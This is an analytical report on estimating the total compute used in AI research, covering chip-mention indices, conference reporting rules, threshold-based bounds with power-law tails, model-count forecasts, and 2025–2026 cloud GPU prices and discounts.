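Air Street Press used papers published up to 1 June 2025 to project a fall to 43,300 for the full year, the first drop in six years. It suggested that work on newly installed chips had not come out yet, large companies were publishing less, and more researchers were using cloud services or commercial models without naming the hardware. It said higher GPU costs might also have pushed some academics towards smaller experiments. Only this last reason would mean that researchers were using less compute.

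Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects a recovery to 49,339 in 2026, up 10.7% from 2025 and just above the 2024 peak. This implies a final 2025 figure of about 44,600, so the earlier projection was about 3% too low if both figures cover the same chips. The 2026 projection uses papers published up to 1 June, and the charts in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) now include papers up to 1 September.

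The newer post describes the 49,339 as "chip-citation counts", while the 2025 post refers to papers. If a paper that used both Nvidia and AMD chips counts once for each company, there are fewer than 49,339 separate papers.

The index gives every mention the same weight, which is a more serious limitation for estimating compute. A paper that used one GPU for an afternoon counts as much as one that used thousands for a month. In the 2026 projection, Apple chips have 998 mentions and AMD's have 472, probably because many researchers run small models on their Macs. The A100 has 15,327 mentions, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and the similar H200. Yet the large clusters that Air Street Press tracks contain about 461,000 chips of the H100's generation and only about 41,000 A100s. Many of the newer chips belong to companies that publish little about how they use them, including 200,000 in one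 cluster built by xAI.

Better reporting also affects the index. Among the language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues studied, the share that named a GPU model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. If the rest of AI followed the same trend, the number of papers naming a chip would have nearly doubled even with no change in the number of papers using GPUs.

Commercial models have the opposite effect, because papers that rely on them may mention no hardware. Hao and colleagues found that closed models such as GPT were the second most used kind in foundation-model papers, after open models such as Meta's Llama. If researchers move from their own GPUs to commercial models, the number of chip mentions and the total reported capability can both fall while the compute behind their work grows.

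The index is more useful for choosing prices. Of the 44,715 Nvidia mentions projected for 2026, about 34% are for the A100, 22% for the H100 or H200, and 15% for the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Pricing every GPU-hour at H100 rates would misrepresent what most of these researchers use. However, the shares are based on papers rather than GPU-hours, and the newest chips probably account for a larger share of the compute than of the mentions.

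### Do reporting rules work?

Some conferences ask authors about their compute in a submission checklist. Of the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, NeurIPS asks for the most detail. Under its guidelines, authors should name the type of processor, say whether they used their own cluster or a cloud provider, and give the compute for each run and the estimated total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because other experiments failed. ICML asks more briefly about the amount of compute and the type of hardware. ICLR and COLM, a newer conference on language models, require neither, though authors can include the information in a reproducibility statement.

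The language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL share a checklist that includes a question on model size, computing budget and hardware.

Hao and colleagues found higher reporting rates at conferences with reporting requirements, but this is only weak evidence that the requirements work, because the conferences also differ in topic and in who submits papers. Checklists could have contributed to the growth in reporting that Chen and colleagues observed, but researchers may also have become more interested in hardware as their models grew.

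Differences between the three conferences in that study make the effect look less certain. They use nearly the same checklist, but 55% of EMNLP papers named a GPU model, compared with 50% at ACL and 31% at NAACL. NAACL does not take place every year, so timing may explain some of the gap.

Checklists seem to have done less to get authors to report running time, which estimators need most. Most of the 240 GPU-reporting papers that Chen and colleagues checked included neither running time nor any other measure of GPU use. An author can answer "yes" to a checklist question about computing and point to a section that only names the chips. When Chen and colleagues built their test set, they used these answers to find relevant passages but did not accept a "yes" as proof that a paper described its GPUs.

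Reviewer guidelines also do little to stop authors from leaving this information out. Hao and colleagues found no specific instruction to consider computing resources in the guidelines of NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. COLM asks reviewers to remember that most researchers lack access to large-scale computing, but it doesn't ask them to check whether authors have reported what they used.

Chen and colleagues want papers to report GPU models, numbers, running times and utilisation, as well as compute provided by outside companies. The most useful single addition for estimating total cost would be the project's total GPU-hours for each type of chip, with spending on commercial models listed separately. Most authors could probably give at least an approximate figure, since those surveyed supplied running times for 281 of 312 papers.

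Conference rules would not apply to models that developers release without submitting a paper. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform. It found that developers rarely disclosed training hardware in the models' descriptions, code pages or any accompanying papers.

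## How do counts of papers above compute thresholds give a total?

To estimate total compute, it can be enough to know how many papers used more than certain fixed amounts, called compute thresholds. Most papers give too little detail for an exact compute figure, but a reader can often make a rough estimate. For example, eight A100s at 40% utilisation take about 28 hours to do 10^20 FLOP and 12 days to do 10^21. If a paper's experiments on that hardware must have taken more than two days but less than a week, the paper falls between the 10^20 and 10^21 thresholds.

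### From counts to bounds

The estimator chooses thresholds, usually ten times apart, and counts the papers above each one. Subtracting each count from the count at the next lower threshold gives the number of papers in the band between them. Multiplying that number by the band's lower threshold gives the least compute those papers could have used, and multiplying it by the upper threshold gives the most. Adding the minimums for all the bands gives a lower bound on the total, and adding the maximums gives an upper bound.

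Nobody seems to have published such counts for AI papers, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in one year 10,000 papers used more than 10^20 FLOP, 1,000 used more than 10^21, 100 used more than 10^22, 10 used more than 10^23, and none used more than 10^24.

| Band (FLOP) | Papers | Lower bound (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 9,000 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
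| 10^21 to 10^22 | 900 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 90 | 9 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 10 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

The upper bound is ten times the lower bound because the top of each band is ten times the bottom. With thresholds a factor of two apart, the upper bound would be at most twice the lower, but few papers give enough detail to sort them that finely.

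For a single best guess, the estimator has to assume something about where papers lie within each band. In the example, the number of papers above a threshold falls tenfold each time the threshold rises tenfold. If it falls at the same rate within the bands, most papers lie near the lower edge, and the average paper in a band uses

ln 10 / (1 − 1/10) ≈ 2.56

times as much compute as the lower edge. The total is then 2.56 × 3.7 × 10^24, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming that the average paper lies halfway between the edges would give more than twice as much.

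Two small sets of real figures can test this arithmetic. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 techniques used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine techniques needed a negligible amount, and the figures for the other 27 add up to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using only the number of techniques in each tenfold band of compute gives bounds of 7.6 × 10^23 and 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP and a best guess of 1.9 × 10^24, which is about 30% too high.

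The other set is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives training compute for 25 of them, which adds up to about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP. Counts above thresholds would give bounds of 4.3 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP and a best guess of 1.1 × 10^27, about 11% below the actual sum. xAI's Grok-3 alone makes up 37% of that sum.

Both best guesses are good enough for a rough total. But both sets cover unusually prominent work, so they do not show how compute is distributed across ordinary papers. In Barnett's data, the highest band has seven entries and the lowest has two, which reverses the pattern in the invented example.

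Mistakes in sorting papers into bands do not cancel out either. When low-compute papers greatly outnumber high-compute ones, there are more papers just below a threshold than just above it, so overestimates move more papers above the threshold than underestimates move below it. Suppose the tenfold pattern continues below the lowest threshold and 90% of the estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth, with errors equally likely in both directions. The count above each threshold will then be about 25% too high on average. If 90% are only within a factor of 10, the count will average about 2.7 times the true number. Someone who carefully checks a sample of papers can measure these errors and correct for them.

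### Papers outside the bands

The example's 10,000 papers include only those above the lowest threshold. If there were 250,000 AI papers that year, close to Stanford HAI's count for 2024, the other 240,000 would each have used less than 10^20 FLOP. Some would be purely theoretical and use almost none. But if they all came close to the threshold, they would add nearly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the best guess for the 10,000 papers above it.

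The true figure would probably be much lower. If the tenfold pattern continued for one more band, 90,000 papers would fall between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP and add about 2.3 × 10^24. The pattern could not continue below that, because the next band would need 900,000 papers and only 150,000 would remain. Those could add at most 1.5 × 10^24. Together, the papers below 10^20 FLOP would raise the best guess by 24–40%. Leaving them out is a modest error if the pattern holds, but checking that requires a count of papers above 10^19 FLOP.

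Missing a large paper can matter more, because one overlooked paper at 10^25 FLOP would more than double the best guess, from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.95 × 10^25. If the tenfold pattern continued upwards, an average of one paper a year would exceed 10^24 FLOP and one every ten years would exceed 10^25. About 37% of years would have no paper above 10^24 by chance, so finding none in one year is weak evidence that such papers don't exist.

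The band above the highest threshold has no upper edge, so the method cannot give an upper bound for it unless the estimator sets a ceiling. The largest known training run would be almost useless as a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that this run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than 50 times the best guess for all 10,000 papers in the example combined. It is better to search for the largest projects by name and estimate each one separately, using bands only for the rest.

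### How heavy is the tail?

The invented example follows a power law. For a quantity with a power-law tail, the share of papers that use more than x FLOP is

(x_min / x)^α

where x_min is the value at which the tail starts and α is the exponent. A larger exponent means that big projects are rarer. In the example α is 1, since ten times the compute means a tenth as many papers. Some references, such as *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, use a different exponent that is higher by one, so an exponent of 1 here would be 2 there.

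When α is 1, every tenfold band contains the same total compute, because each band has a tenth as many papers as the one below it and those papers use ten times as much compute on average. Each band contains about 79% as much compute as the one below it when α is 1.1, and about 26% more when α is 0.9.

The mean of the distribution is

x_min × α / (α − 1)

if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. The compute used by real papers is of course finite, since there are only so many chips. But with an exponent of 1 or less, the total depends on where the largest projects stop, and the average from a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows and takes in rarer, larger projects. Multiplying such an average by the number of papers would usually give too low a total.

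The data from Chen and colleagues on language-processing papers give a hint about the exponent. If a power law holds for all papers, the share of the total that belongs to the top fifth is

0.2^(1 − 1/α).

Chen and colleagues found that the top fifth had 84–90% of reported capability, which would imply an exponent of about 1.12 to 1.07. The mean would then be 9 to 15 times x_min, so this small difference in the exponent changes the total by about 60%.

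This formula is exact only for an unlimited number of papers. From 2020 to 2023, Chen and colleagues had an average of about 550 papers a year that gave both the model and the number of GPUs. In a sample of that size, an exponent of 1.07 would typically put only about 75% of the total in the top fifth of papers, because the sample would probably miss the rarest and largest projects. A share of 84–90% would suggest an exponent of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, so we can't tell from these data whether the exponent is above or below 1.

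The figures are also for reported capability, which doesn't include running time. If, for example, projects with ten times the capability run for twice as long, an exponent of 1.1 for capability becomes about 0.85 for compute.

A power law may not be the right description. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a standard guide to the statistics, warns that few real phenomena follow a power law over their whole range and that researchers can rarely be certain that their data do. It also explains that common methods, such as fitting a line by least squares, can give substantially wrong exponents. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) covers cases like the threshold method, where only the number of items in each band is known.

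Using the power law only within bands avoids much of this problem. In the example, if the counts are right, the best guess must lie between 3.7 × 10^24 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP whatever the exponent. Using a power law to guess how many papers lie above the highest threshold is much riskier.

### Counts and forecasts of AI models

The closest actual counts are of AI models, not papers. Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but it stops in mid-2025, so that number is now best treated as a minimum. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

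Epoch AI found candidate models by reviewing recent releases from big developers, leaderboards of test scores, and the most-downloaded large models. When a developer gave too little information, Epoch AI often estimated a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute was known. When checked on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

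Errors of that size can easily change the counts above the highest thresholds. Only two of the estimates are above 10^26 FLOP: 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If the second is too high by a factor of two, only Grok-3 is above 10^26. Such an overestimate is quite plausible, because Kaplan has said that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

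In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes, based on how developers had divided it in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training compute in their data.

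In that pattern, each tenfold band has roughly the same number of models, so it contains about ten times as much compute as the band below. If papers followed the same pattern, an estimator could ignore projects that used less than a tenth of the largest project's compute and miss only about 10% of the total. In the invented example, the same shortcut would miss more than 70%. The pattern for models may be partly due to the data, however, because small models are less likely to be in a database.

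Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) took a similar approach and produced an interactive forecasting tool. It first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of the hardware, its speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then used data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how the compute of other models is distributed relative to the largest. Finally, it drew a projected number of models from this distribution and counted how many exceeded each threshold.

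The table shows Epoch AI's three scenarios. The last two columns are running totals of notable models, meaning models that meet Epoch AI's criteria for importance.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
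| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

To test the method, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019.

Epoch AI also added up the compute of all the models in its forecast to check whether there would be enough electricity for them. In an early version of the median scenario, the largest cluster cost about $300 billion. The total power demand looked too high, so Epoch AI reduced the cost to $200 billion and made a similar cut in the aggressive scenario. Someone estimating the total compute used in the literature could similarly check it against the number of chips researchers have.

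In the median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest training run. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute, as Kumar and Manning's pattern implies, the average model within a factor of ten of the largest uses about 39% as much compute as the largest. Epoch AI expects 11 such models in 2030, which together would use 4.3 times as much as the largest run, or about 4.8 times with all the smaller models included. This method gives a rough total for well-known models, but it leaves out most research papers.

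The median scenario assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but known runs have grown more slowly. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and it used only slightly more compute than Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter that he didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, because such a run would have used about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months.

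This and Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP suggest that the median forecast for 10^26 was too high, at least for the first two years. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies have become more secretive about their largest runs.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Epoch AI's "large-scale" threshold of 10^23 FLOP is fixed, so the number of models above it grows quickly. The first two, both versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, came out in 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 by spring 2024. A year later, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above the threshold.

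A moving threshold rises with the largest models. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. Another option is to count all models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a fairly steady 14 to 16 of these a year through 2028, while the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP keeps rising.

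Fixed thresholds are more convenient for estimating a total in FLOP because each band covers the same range of compute every year. But the estimator has to keep adding higher thresholds. If the highest were 10^23 FLOP, a model that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP would fall in the same open-ended band as Grok 4, which used 2,500 times as much.

Growth in the number of papers above a fixed threshold can also be misleading. Suppose every paper in the invented example used four times as much compute the next year. The number above 10^21 FLOP would rise from 1,000 to about 4,000, even though the number of papers published had not changed. The number within a factor of ten of the paper that used the most compute would stay the same. A threshold that moves with the top paper is therefore better for seeing whether more groups are working near the frontier, and a fixed one is better for measuring how much compute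 they use.

### Why a list of models is not a count of papers

Databases of notable models cover the largest projects best. Epoch AI found that of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a compute estimate. Its forecasts could therefore be too low by a factor of four or more at thresholds a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the largest run. A paper that used 10^20 FLOP is about five million times smaller than the largest run.

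Epoch AI's criteria for notability make this worse for ordinary research. A model can qualify by having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or the best performance on a recognised test, among other ways. Under Epoch AI's current rules, it can also qualify if training it cost over $1 million and at least 1% as much as training the most expensive model so far. The cost requirement therefore rises as the largest models become more expensive. The citation requirement has also risen, from 1,000 in the 2025 report to 5,000 now. Counts of notable models from different versions of the database may not be comparable, especially for smaller models.

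Even a complete list of models would differ from a list of papers, because one paper can involve many models. OpenAI's estimate for the Transformer, 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, covers one model. Barnett added up the compute for all the models in the same paper, including those testing variations of the design, and got 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about five times as much and enough to move the paper up a band. For a paper with many models, Epoch AI's database may list only the one that used the most compute.

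Several papers can also share one model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published separate papers on its V3 model and on R1, which it made by training V3 further. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because it does not count further training separately. This avoids counting the original training run twice, but it also excludes any paper that reports only fine-tuning of someone else's model, however many GPU-hours the fine-tuning used.

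Many models also have no paper. Of the 81 models Rahman and colleagues found, 53 had some kind of academic write-up, but only 17 appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Companies developed 71 of the models on their own, and universities developed two. A total that counts only peer-reviewed papers would leave out most of these models, while one that accepts any technical report would include many more.

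Model databases can still help with the highest bands. Rahman and colleagues searched the academic literature as well as leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English. The literature search found no large models that they hadn't already found elsewhere, so they probably missed few published projects above 10^23 FLOP. An estimator could take the largest projects with papers from such a database and add any other large experiments those papers describe. For the lower bands, the estimator would have to read a random sample of papers.

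## What does the compute cost on a public cloud, before and after discounts?

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The 10,000 papers in the invented example used about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 6.7 million H100 GPU-hours and cost $20 million at $3 an hour. But in the second half of 2026, cloud companies advertised H100s at $0.79 to $12.29 an hour, so the same compute could cost from $5 million to $82 million. The chip is much the same at every price, so the differences come from the seller and the terms the customer agrees to.

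### How clouds sell AI chips

With on-demand rental, customers start a machine when they need it and pay until they shut it down. Sochat and Milroy (2025) explain in *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* that this works badly when chips are scarce. Customers often have to request a quota before they can rent GPUs, and a quota doesn't guarantee that any machines will be available. In one performance study, researchers incurred a $4,000 charge while waiting for machines that the cloud never supplied.

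To get a committed price, the customer agrees to pay for a fixed period, usually one or three years, including hours when the machine sits idle. Spot machines are cheaper because they use spare capacity, which the provider can take back at any time.

Some clouds also sell reserved blocks of capacity for shorter periods. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers book a block up to eight weeks ahead, for a day to several weeks, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. In an example from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a customer in March 2025 books four machines, each with eight H100s, for 48 hours at $31.46 per machine-hour. The customer pays $6,041 in advance for all 192 machine-hours, and shutting the machines down an hour early doesn't reduce the charge.

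Google sells similar reservations under the name "Calendar mode". It also offers "Flex-start", for customers willing to wait until its scheduler finds capacity. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* explains that Flex-start customers pay only for the time they use, while Calendar mode customers pay for the whole reservation.

### What the hourly price includes

A GPU needs ordinary processors and memory to feed it data, and most clouds now include these in the hourly price. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, used to bill them separately. In October 2025 it worked out the price of a machine with one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, as

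$2.668 (GPU) + 16 × $0.012 (processors) + 200 × $0.0032 (gigabytes of memory) = $3.50 an hour.

The GPU made up only 76% of this price. Google's prices for A100 and H100 machines also cover the processors, memory and any bundled local storage. For older chips such as the V100, however, Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the GPU alone, and the customer pays extra for the rest of the machine. Comparing the two kinds of price directly therefore makes the older chips look cheaper than they are.

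Long-term storage usually costs extra. At the rates in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing*, keeping 10,000 gigabytes on a shared file system costs $800 a month, the same as renting an H100 for 178 hours. That matters for a small project with a lot of data but hardly at all for one that uses 100,000 GPU-hours. Moving data out of the cloud is free with some providers and expensive with others. Sochat and Milroy cite estimates that clouds mark up the cost of outgoing data by 3.5 to 80 times. The advertised prices also leave out taxes.

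### H100 prices in late 2026

The table gives the price per GPU-hour. For machines with eight H100s, it is the price of the machine divided by eight.

| Provider | Terms | Price per H100 GPU-hour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | On-demand | $12.29 | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud | On-demand | $11.06 | September 2026 |
| AWS | On-demand | $6.88 | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Spot | $6.64 | Undated |
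| AWS | Reserved block | $5.97 | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Reserved (Calendar mode) | $5.20 | Before November 2026 update |
| Google Cloud | Flex-start | $4.79 | Before November 2026 update |
| Nebius | On-demand | $4.50 | November 2026 |
| Runpod | On-demand | $3.99 | October 2026 |
| VESSL AI | On-demand | $3.57 | Undated |
| Akash Network | Marketplace average | $2.73 | November 2026 |
| Nebius | Spot | from $0.79 | November 2026 |

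Google's spot, reserved and Flex-start prices come from its own price lists, including *Spot VMs pricing*. The Nebius prices and those in VESSL AI's *What you pay for, before what it costs* also come from the companies' own lists. Akash Network runs a marketplace where many owners rent out GPUs, and its figure is a weighted average.

The other prices are second-hand. Laurent's *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (2026) gives the on-demand prices for Google and AWS, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the latest AWS block price. The figures for Azure and Runpod come from Spheron, a GPU rental company that competes with both. The Azure figure is the least certain because IntuitionLabs lists Azure at $6.98, though possibly for a different type of machine.

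The three biggest clouds charge considerably more than specialist clouds. Google's on-demand price also varies by region, reaching about $15.83 in the most expensive one, 43% more than in the cheapest, according to *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-8g*.

Spot is not always the cheapest option. Google's spot price for the H100 is higher than its reserved and Flex-start prices. It is also higher than Google's spot price for the B200, a newer and faster chip, which works out at $4.95. Spot prices depend on how much capacity is left over, so they can be a poor guide to how much compute a chip provides.

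### Prices fell in 2025 and rose in 2026

In June 2025, AWS cut its on-demand prices by up to 45% for H100 machines and up to 33% for A100 machines, according to its *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). If the current $6.88 reflects the full 45% cut, the earlier price was about $12.50. One-year contracts for H100s reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

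Prices then started rising. By March 2026, one-year contracts cost $2.35, almost 40% more, and SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Early in the year, AWS also raised the price of reserved H200 blocks by about 15% in most regions. In October, Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Its on-demand H200 price rose to $5.40, 54% more than a year earlier.

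Prices have also been volatile. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100 rental price reached $3.28 in early September, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In late November, H100 and H200 prices were still rising week to week, and the implied rental price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

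On-demand list prices don't always reflect these movements. AWS charged $55.04 an hour for an eight-H100 machine when Sochat and Milroy wrote their 2025 paper, and it charged the same in October 2026. Meanwhile, its price for a reserved block rose by 52%, from $3.93 per GPU-hour in March 2025 to $5.97. Measured against AWS's current on-demand price, the discount for reserving a block shrank from 43% to 13%.

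Because of these changes, any estimate in dollars needs a date. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. That range covers the one-year contract prices of late 2025 and early 2026, but most on-demand prices in the table are well above that range.

### Discounts for commitment

In April 2026, a one-year AWS commitment that applied to any type of machine took 21% off the on-demand price of an H100, while one limited to a single family of machines took off 37%, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*. The 37% discount works out to a price of $4.33 per GPU-hour. Committing to the more flexible plan for three years raised its discount only to 27%.

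Google's discounts are larger but start from a higher price. A one-year commitment cuts the price of an H100 by about 31%, to $7.67 per GPU-hour, and a three-year commitment cuts it by 56%, to $4.86. Even with a one-year commitment, an H100 costs more on Google than it does on demand on AWS. Google's discounts on the much older V100 are similar, at 37% for one year and 55% for three.

Anyone can get these discounts in principle, but many research projects are too short to benefit. A one-year commitment at a 37% discount is cheaper than paying on demand only if the customer uses the machine for more than 63% of the year. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project lasted 123 days. Renting eight H100s from AWS for that long would cost about $162,000 on demand, compared with about $304,000 for a one-year commitment. A university could share one commitment among many projects, as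 long as they don't all need the machines just before the same conference deadline.

Specialist clouds also offer commitments, but many don't publish the price. VESSL AI, for example, quotes a rate based on the type of GPU, the number of machines and the length of the contract. In 2024, however, Lambda advertised H100s at $1.89 an hour to customers who took at least 64 of them for three years (*Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*).

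### Discounts for interruptible machines

Spot discounts vary much more. Google advertises savings of up to 91%, but its spot price for an H100 is only 40% below its on-demand price. Nebius's lowest spot price, $0.79, is 82% below on-demand. Nebius can change its spot prices as often as every 15 minutes, so $0.79 is unreliable for estimating the cost of a job that runs for weeks.

Interruptions also waste some of the compute. A training program can save its progress from time to time, but when the provider takes the machine back, the program loses everything since the last save. It also has to load the model again before it can continue. The price of useful compute is

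**effective price = spot price / (1 − share of compute lost)**

If a job loses 20% of its compute, Google's spot price of $6.64 becomes $8.30 per useful GPU-hour. That is still less than Google's on-demand price, but more than AWS's.

Spot prices most help researchers who have many small, independent jobs, such as testing the same model with different settings. Sochat and Milroy warn that spot machines are risky for large scientific simulations, where losing one machine can crash the whole run. Large training runs can have the same problem, since many GPUs work on one model and constantly exchange results. The papers that use most of the compute can therefore probably make the least use of spot prices.

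### Why big customers pay less than list price

Customers who rent many GPUs can also get volume discounts. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists B200 clusters, rented for two weeks to a year, at $9.86 per GPU-hour for 16 GPUs, $9.36 for 64 and $8.87 for 256 or more. The largest published discount is about 10%. For contracts of more than a year, Lambda asks customers to contact its sales team.

Private deals probably cut prices much further. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions at specialist clouds, while the median advertised price across 36 offers from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The transaction price was 22% lower, although some of the difference may be due to which providers and contract lengths each figure covers.

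The gap is wider for the biggest clouds. SemiAnalysis's figure of $2.35 for one-year contracts in March 2026 was 66% below AWS's on-demand price and 46% below AWS's best one-year price. Customers who could sign a one-year contract therefore had much cheaper options than the big clouds' list prices, though this doesn't show that AWS itself sold at $2.35.

Large buyers pay less than list price partly because they sign long contracts, which assure a cloud company that someone will pay for the thousands of chips it buys. New contracts at CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist cloud companies, run for about five years on average, according to Spheron. A doctoral student who needs eight GPUs next week has much less bargaining power.

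Some market indices are designed to correct for this. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines list prices from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of what customers pay under contract. An index like this would be a better source for a single market price in a given month than one cloud's list price.

### Credits and academic programmes

None of the price lists above has a lower hourly rate for academics. Support for researchers usually comes as credits to spend on cloud services, or as free time on a shared public or university cluster.

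The easiest credit to get is also very small. Google gives new customers $300 in credit, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Google Cloud GPU rental pricing*. This would pay for 27 hours on one H100 at the on-demand price, if Google approves the customer's GPU quota.

Research credits can be much larger, but they are worth their face value only to someone who would otherwise have paid the list price. For example, $10,000 in AWS credits buys about 1,450 H100 GPU-hours at the on-demand price. Customers of specialist clouds were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour in October 2026, and at that price the same compute would cost about $4,000.

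Cloud companies also have commercial reasons to give credits. Sochat and Milroy point out that a provider can expect the research group to become a profitable customer later, but this may not happen if the group has little influence over what its university buys. They also note that grants are one-time money, so a group that pays for cloud computing from a grant can't always repeat the purchase.

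A credit doesn't change how much compute a project used or what it would cost someone else to rent, so an estimate of replacement cost should include the amount covered by credits. That amount should be subtracted only when estimating how much the researchers spent.

### FLOP per dollar

A price per hour becomes more useful when the estimator combines it with the speed of the chip:

**FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 / price per GPU-hour**

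By this formula, an H100 at 40% utilisation and $3 an hour delivers about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The next table applies the formula to other prices and to older chips, using peak speeds of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 125 TFLOP/s for the V100. It then recalculates the cost of the 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the invented example.

| Chip and terms | Price per GPU-hour | FLOP per dollar | Cost of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
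|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Google on-demand | $11.06 | 1.3 × 10^17 | $74 million |
| H100, AWS on-demand | $6.88 | 2.1 × 10^17 | $46 million |
| H100, Google spot | $6.64 | 2.1 × 10^17 | $44 million |
| H100, Google three-year commitment | $4.86 | 2.9 × 10^17 | $32 million |
| H100, Nebius on-demand | $4.50 | 3.2 × 10^17 | $30 million |
| H100, AWS one-year commitment | $4.33 | 3.3 × 10^17 | $29 million |
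| H100, transaction index | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10^17 | $18 million |
| H100, lowest Nebius spot price | $0.79 | 1.8 × 10^18 | $5 million |
| A100, Google on-demand | $3.67 | 1.2 × 10^17 | $78 million |
| A100, Google spot | $2.12 | 2.1 × 10^17 | $45 million |
| A100, AWS reserved block | $1.48 | 3.0 × 10^17 | $31 million |
| V100, Google on-demand (GPU only) | $2.48 | 7.3 × 10^16 | $131 million |

Whether the A100 or the H100 provides more compute per dollar depends on the provider and its current prices. The A100 costs far less per hour but has less than a third of the H100's peak speed. At Google's on-demand prices, the two provide almost the same compute per dollar. On Akash, the H100 provides about 73% more, because it costs only 83% more per hour. On AWS's price list for blocks from before October 2026, the cheaper of two A100 machines provided about 11% more than the H100.

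The V100, which Google offered years before the other two, is now an expensive way to buy compute. The newest chips can also be poor value. At Nebius, the B200 costs 1.9 times as much as the H100, so it is better value only for jobs it runs more than 1.9 times as fast.

At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, every cost in the table would double.

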